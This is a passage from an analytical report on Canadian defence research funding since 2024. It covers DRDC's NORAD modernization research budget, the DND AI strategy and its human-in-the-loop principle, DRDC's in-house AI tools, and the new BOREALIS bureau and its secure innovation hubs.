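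DND promised three documents in response to the evaluation:

- a report on options for better governance and closer contact with the military, by September 2024
- a framework for collecting problems from clients and sending each to the most suitable programme, by December 2024
- a concept paper on new uses for Vote 10 money, by December 2024

It is unclear whether the department finished them. The Department of National Defence's annual report for 2024-25, a year that includes both deadlines, does not mention any of the three. It does describe some practical changes, including the first version of an online portal for assessing applications and a larger role for military users in defining problems. But it also lists requests that companies and researchers were still making, which are much the same as the complaints in 2022: clearer challenges, earlier contact with users and a better path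 to adoption.

In the same report, the official in charge of IDEaS called moving innovations into use the programme's "number one priority", but the work it describes still mostly involved exploring options with the federal purchasing department.

The main practical step is the POINT pilot, which includes an option to buy successful solutions. DND says it issued the first call in 2025-26 and plans more for 2026-27. The pilot addresses the problem more directly than any of the three promised documents.

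It is too early to judge the pilot. A company that enters at the concept stage needs about 18 months of funded work before it can start building a prototype, so purchases from such projects are unlikely before late 2027. Purchases from companies that enter with a mature product could come sooner.

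## What did the 2024 policy give DRDC, and what has been added since?

The funding table in the 2024 policy shows no new money for DRDC. DRDC's large increase comes from the 2022 NORAD modernization plan, under which the government had approved $1.3 billion for research by January 2025. Since then, DRDC has also gained a coordinating role through BOREALIS, a new federal research bureau. However, most of the research money in the government's 2026 industrial strategy goes to a different organisation.

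### The 2024 policy

The Department of National Defence's *Our North, Strong and Free* (2024) promises $8.1 billion over five years and $73 billion over 20. The department's funding table divides this among 17 items, mostly buildings, maintenance, ammunition and new equipment, and none is for DRDC or IDEaS. The only innovation item is the NATO Innovation Fund, with $53 million over five years and $107 million over 20, or about 0.15% of the 20-year total. Other items, such as the $2.8 billion for intelligence and cyber operations, may include some research, but the table is not detailed enough to show whether they do.

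The government also reallocated $694 million over 20 years from the 2017 policy to the new one. The table does not show which 2017 initiatives lost money, so it is unclear whether IDEaS was among them.

DRDC and IDEaS are also missing from the chapter on industry, innovation and digital tools, the Department of National Defence's *III. Delivering on this Vision*, and from the list of achievements since 2017 in the department's *Annex B*. That list includes a cyber security certification programme but is mostly about ships, aircraft and vehicles, so the omission doesn't prove that officials thought IDEaS had failed. The omission is still odd, because IDEaS was a $1.6 billion programme and the largest research commitment in the 2017 policy.

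One of the policy's promises about technology is to expand the use of "artificial intelligence-driven data management tools" as part of an effort to replace paper and outdated software. The examples are hiring, security screening and sharing information, so the promise is mainly about administration. It has no separate budget.

Two other promises concern NATO. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) sets challenges for companies, much as IDEaS does, and was already establishing a regional office in Halifax when the policy came out. The office opened in October 2024, according to the Department of National Defence's *NATO DIANA officially opens North American headquarters in Halifax* (2024). The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund owned by several governments, invests in start-ups working on technologies such as AI, autonomy and quantum devices, so Canada's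 contribution does not pay for research at DRDC.

The fourth promise, research for NORAD modernization, matters far more to DRDC, but it was not new. Komal (2025) said in *Continental Defence S&T Initiatives*, a talk at the Royal Military College, that the 2024 policy "reinforces previous commitments" to science and technology.

### Research for NORAD modernization

The government put the cost of the 2022 plan at $38.6 billion. The Department of National Defence's *Annex C*, which restates the plan in the 2024 policy, gives sums for surveillance, command systems, missiles and infrastructure. It gives no sum for the fifth part, science and technology, but lists nine priority areas, including "autonomy and counter-autonomy" and "cyber and artificial intelligence".

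The missing figure is $4.23 billion over 20 years, according to Defence Research and Development Canada's *Work with the national leader in defence and security science and technology* (2026). That is about 11% of the plan. The $4.23 billion includes $1.28 billion for 2024-25 to 2027-28, which matches the $1.3 billion that Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves spending, had "recently approved" when Komal spoke.

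Funding has risen steeply. The earlier Arctic surveillance programme had $133 million over five years, or about $27 million a year. The 2021 federal budget then provided $266 million over five years as interim funding, or about $53 million a year. The current NORAD funding averages $320 million a year, not far below the $400 million that DND reports as DRDC's whole annual budget. That budget also has to cover IDEaS and DRDC's own staff, so it probably excludes most of the NORAD money.

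Komal's slides list 12 research initiatives and give approved sums for most of them. The table combines the two on over-the-horizon radar.

| Initiative | Approved ($ millions) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All-domain operations | 225 | Detect and counter advanced weapons using linked systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space |
| Arctic research | 161 | Improve research sites, power supply, mobility and soldiers' health in the Arctic |
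| Semi-autonomous systems | 112 | Make uncrewed vehicles more capable where conditions change fast or communications are poor |
| Counter-drone systems | 77 | Detect, track and stop single drones and swarms |
| Quantum technologies | 71 | Improve sensing, communications and navigation without GPS |
| Over-the-horizon radar | 44 | Extend the radar's range and find other uses for it |
| Satellites in low orbit | 38 | Link sensors and forces, especially near the pole |
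| Cyber operations | 23 | Find weaknesses, protect older equipment and automate some cyber work |
| Space monitoring | 7 | Track suspicious activity in orbit with a small satellite called Redwing |

These sums total $758 million. The slides list no amount for space-based radar or missile threats, so those two initiatives and any general costs presumably account for the remaining $500 million or so.

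The amount for AI and autonomy depends on what one counts. The semi-autonomous systems initiative, which explicitly covers "scalable autonomy" and AI, has $112 million, about 9% of the total. "Algorithmic warfare" is one of seven strands in the all-domain initiative and has no published budget. Adding all of the all-domain, cyber and counter-drone money would raise the amount to $437 million, about a third of the total. That is a generous upper limit, since it would include a lot of ordinary radar and weapons research.

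Even the lower figure is almost six times what IDEaS gave the semi-finalists in its NORAD contest. The funding is also the best evidence of sustained work on the 2017 promise to research remotely piloted systems on land, at sea and in the air. In the near term, DRDC wants to fit drones to navy ships, make Chinook helicopters more autonomous, and use uncrewed vehicles to evacuate casualties, deliver supplies and breach minefields. It is also studying how people can supervise several vehicles at once.

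Most of the longer-term results that DRDC expects are advice, such as which uncrewed vehicles the navy should use to hunt submarines and what autonomy the air force's next tactical helicopters will need. The $112 million will therefore not buy a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

The radar work follows from the Arctic programme. DRDC wants to test whether over-the-horizon radar can reach 3,000 km by bouncing signals off a higher layer of the polar ionosphere, 200 to 300 km up. That layer is less stable, so a single radar may not locate a target accurately. DRDC therefore plans to add a second system near Tuktoyaktuk and Inuvik, in the Northwest Territories, to observe the same target from another angle. The experiment accounts for $40 million of the radar funding.

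Defence Research and Development Canada's impact report for 2025 describes some early results, including an energy-generating shelter whose prototype the air force used in a NORAD project, and tests of radar-aimed machine guns against small drones. The report also credits the first phase of the NORAD research with the launch of the Gray Jay satellites, though the earlier Arctic programme probably paid for them. DRDC has begun to choose topics for a second phase.

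### The AI Strategy

In March 2024, a month before the new defence policy, DND and the CAF published a separate AI strategy that commits them to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030 (Department of National Defence, 2024). At the time, according to the strategy, each part of the military was dealing with AI on its own, skills were scarce, and there was no roadmap for coordinating investment.

The main proposal is an AI centre for the whole department, modelled on those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It would test AI systems, help units adopt them, and lead development of ethics principles and a risk framework. DRDC's research centres and IDEaS are among the groups that would work with the AI centre to set priorities. The strategy also mentions both as existing ways to work with outside researchers. The department's Digital Transformation Office is responsible for the implementation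 plan, including its timelines and performance indicators, and DRDC does not lead any of the work.

The strategy came with no budget, so DRDC got a role as a partner but no identified money to carry it out. The strategy calls for DND to build the cost of data, computing and staff into its programmes from the start, and suggests "new funding lines" for priority military uses, but does not provide any.

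The strategy tightens the 2017 promise of "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. It allows minimal human involvement in low-risk uses of AI, but says that uses involving lethal force must "always retain the human in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person must approve an action before the machine takes it, so merely supervising a weapon that picks its own targets would not be enough. But the strategy doesn't define the phrase, and the requirement is a guiding principle, which is easier to change than a law.

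### DRDC's own AI tools

DRDC has explored military uses of AI since 2000, according to the Department of National Defence's *The future is now at DRDC* (2026). One recent product is Shadow Maker, a secure tool that helps staff redact sensitive information before releasing documents under access-to-information and privacy laws. Other projects deal with trauma care in the field, ship tracking, and distinguishing post-traumatic stress disorder from concussion.

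The AI strategy contains the best-documented example. In 2018 the navy asked DRDC's Centre for Operational Research and Analysis whether data from ships' sensors could predict mechanical failures. The sensors record the condition of engines and other machinery every half second. The researchers took three years of data from four systems, including the main diesel engine and the gearbox, and combined the readings into five-minute intervals. They labelled each interval as normal or preceding a failure, and checked the failures against maintenance logs.

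They then trained autoencoders on the data. These neural networks learn to compress data and reconstruct it. One that has learned what normal readings look like will reconstruct unusual ones badly, so a large error can serve as a warning. In the first results, the system could predict the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75% of the time.

That sounds useful, but the system also raised false alarms, and the strategy does not give their number. The number matters because a system that warned of a failure every day would catch every failure without being useful. The strategy describes the results as promising enough for more testing, which seems fair.

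DRDC's 2025 impact report describes two other tools. ARAMIS is an AI system for screening video from aircraft, which DRDC tried out at Bold Quest, an exercise with allies. CADET uses cluster analysis to group similar data. In another exercise, it analysed more than 24,000 fictitious social media messages and found the disinformation narratives among them. Real messages would probably be harder to analyse, since they aren't written for an exercise.

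These projects show that DRDC does a fair amount of applied AI work with its own staff. There is much less evidence about how well the tools perform or how many people use them. DRDC has not published its total spending on AI.

### The Defence Industrial Strategy and the National Research Council

The next large change came in February 2026, with the Department of National Defence's *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026). In its 2025 budget, the government had pledged $81.8 billion for defence, including $6.6 billion for this strategy. The government aims to build up Canadian defence companies and buy more from them. The strategy now lists AI and autonomous systems, which the 2017 policy treated vaguely or as research topics, among the "sovereign capabilities" that Canada wants to produce at home.

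One of the ten-year goals is to increase government investment in defence research by 85%, or about 6.3% a year. If the figure is not adjusted for inflation and prices rise by 2% a year, the real increase would be closer to 50%. The goal covers the government as a whole, so it does not guarantee DRDC any of the increase.

Much of the new money in fact goes to the National Research Council (NRC), a federal research organisation outside DND. In March 2026 ministers announced that it would invest more than $900 million under the strategy, according to the National Research Council of Canada's *Canada advances Defence Industrial Strategy to strengthen security, sovereignty and prosperity* (2026). The industrial strategy gives sums for three parts:

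- $460 million over five years for research platforms, which appear to include a Bombardier Global 6500 aircraft
- $244 million to help small and medium-sized companies develop defence and dual-use technology
- $105 million over three years for a drone innovation hub

The rest is for quantum technology and medical countermeasures. The NRC is an understandable choice because it has carried out more than 975 joint projects with DND, its largest client, since 2021 and has an established programme for small companies. But the choice means that DRDC has competition as the government's main channel for defence research.

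The strategy promises better ways for the military to buy successful IDEaS products "where needed", with the new Defence Investment Agency leading the work. This addresses the programme's main weakness, but the strategy sets no sum or deadline.

### What is BOREALIS?

BOREALIS is the government's attempt to coordinate all this. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced it in 2025 as a bureau for research in "frontier technologies" such as AI and quantum computing. Canada has more than 130 federal innovation programmes, according to the Government of Canada's *Bureau of Research, Engineering and Advanced Leadership in Innovation and Science (BOREALIS)*, and companies struggle to find the right one. In *Innovation Panel*, a transcript of a discussion with industry, an official gave this fragmentation and the slow path from the laboratory to military use as the two reasons for creating BOREALIS.

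The BOREALIS Joint Program Office is inside DRDC, which leads the early work. BOREALIS is intended for the CAF and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. IDEaS remains a separate programme, one of those that BOREALIS is supposed to connect. This may change, since the plans for BOREALIS include "program consolidation and streamlining", but there is no public decision to merge IDEaS into it.

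The 2025 budget gave BOREALIS $68.2 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. IDEaS, one of the programmes BOREALIS is meant to coordinate, has awarded an average of $64 million a year. With much less money, BOREALIS will depend on other departments' cooperation for its influence.

So far it has mainly started Defence Innovation Secure Hubs, where researchers, companies and the military can work together on classified technology. There are three:

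- **Maritime:** a $29.4 million pilot in Dartmouth, Nova Scotia, announced in November 2025. It covers undersea surveillance, autonomous vessels and AI for analysing maritime data. DRDC signed the agreements that launched it, according to the Department of National Defence's *Defence Minister McGuinty announces the first project under BOREALIS* (2025).
- **Uncrewed systems:** a hub in Mirabel, Quebec, announced in July 2026, with $29.6 million over two years. The Department of National Defence's *Uncrewed Systems Defence Innovation Secure Hub* (2026) lists counter-drone systems, resupply by autonomous vehicles, and teamwork between crewed and uncrewed vehicles among its uses.
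- **Quantum:** a hub led by the University of Calgary, which the minister launched in August 2026 (Department of National Defence's *Canada strengthens quantum defence innovation through new secure hub* (2026)). The Calgary Journal's *Calgary to house quantum defence hub to develop tech for armed forces* (2026) reports a cost of $20.3 million over two years.

Together the hubs cost $79.3 million, which is more than the initial budget of BOREALIS, so at least $11 million must come from other sources or later years.

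The hubs could help small companies, which often lack the cleared staff and secure rooms that classified work requires. The hubs are also meant for technology at readiness levels 4 to 9, the stages at which IDEaS projects tend to stall. At least one company, DARIT Technologies, has moved from IDEaS to the hubs. It won prizes in two IDEaS counter-drone events and is a member of the Mirabel consortium.

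But the hubs have not made the system simpler. The NRC's drone hub also has a site in the Mirabel area, so different organisations now run two federal drone hubs near each other. DND describes them as complementary, and they differ somewhat. The NRC's hub does research and testing for a broader market and the BOREALIS hub is built around secure military work, but a small drone company might still be unsure which one to contact.

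The industrial strategy also promised a detailed roadmap for BOREALIS and a first round of funded research projects by the third quarter of 2026. That quarter ended in September, and no roadmap seems to be public yet. The government might count the hubs as the first projects, but the hubs are mostly places to do research.

### Has research spending grown?

Asselin and Rowell argue that DND's research spending was about $350 million in 2023-24, the same as in 2005-06. Consumer prices rose by almost half over that period, so this would be a cut of roughly a third in real terms.

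Academica's *U15 praises federal defence and security plan, creation of defence research bureau* reports that Robert Asselin, chief executive of the research university group U15 Canada, praised the creation of BOREALIS. He has an interest in the matter because U15's members could receive some of any new money. U15 Canada (2026) told its members that a new advisory council in the industrial strategy formalises a working group it had set up with DND.

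The figure of $350 million for 2023-24 is still plausible. Defence Research and Development Canada put its own budget, including IDEaS, at $397 million in 2022. The two numbers are similar, though not quite comparable, because a budget is not the same as spending and other parts of DND also pay for research. If the $350 million includes the $57 million that IDEaS awarded in 2023-24, then DND's other research spending had shrunk even before adjusting for inflation, and IDEaS, the 2017 policy's largest research programme, only made up for the loss.

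The comparison ends just before the $1.28 billion for NORAD research begins, however, so it isn't a good guide to current spending. The amount needed to meet the 85% goal also depends on the starting point, for which the industrial strategy gives neither a year nor an amount. An 85% increase on $350 million is about $300 million a year, and the NORAD money already averages $320 million. If the government measures from 2023-24, it could come close to its ten-year goal with money it approved before announcing the goal, provided it keeps NORAD research at the current level after 2028. If it measures from a later year, it will have to find substantially more.
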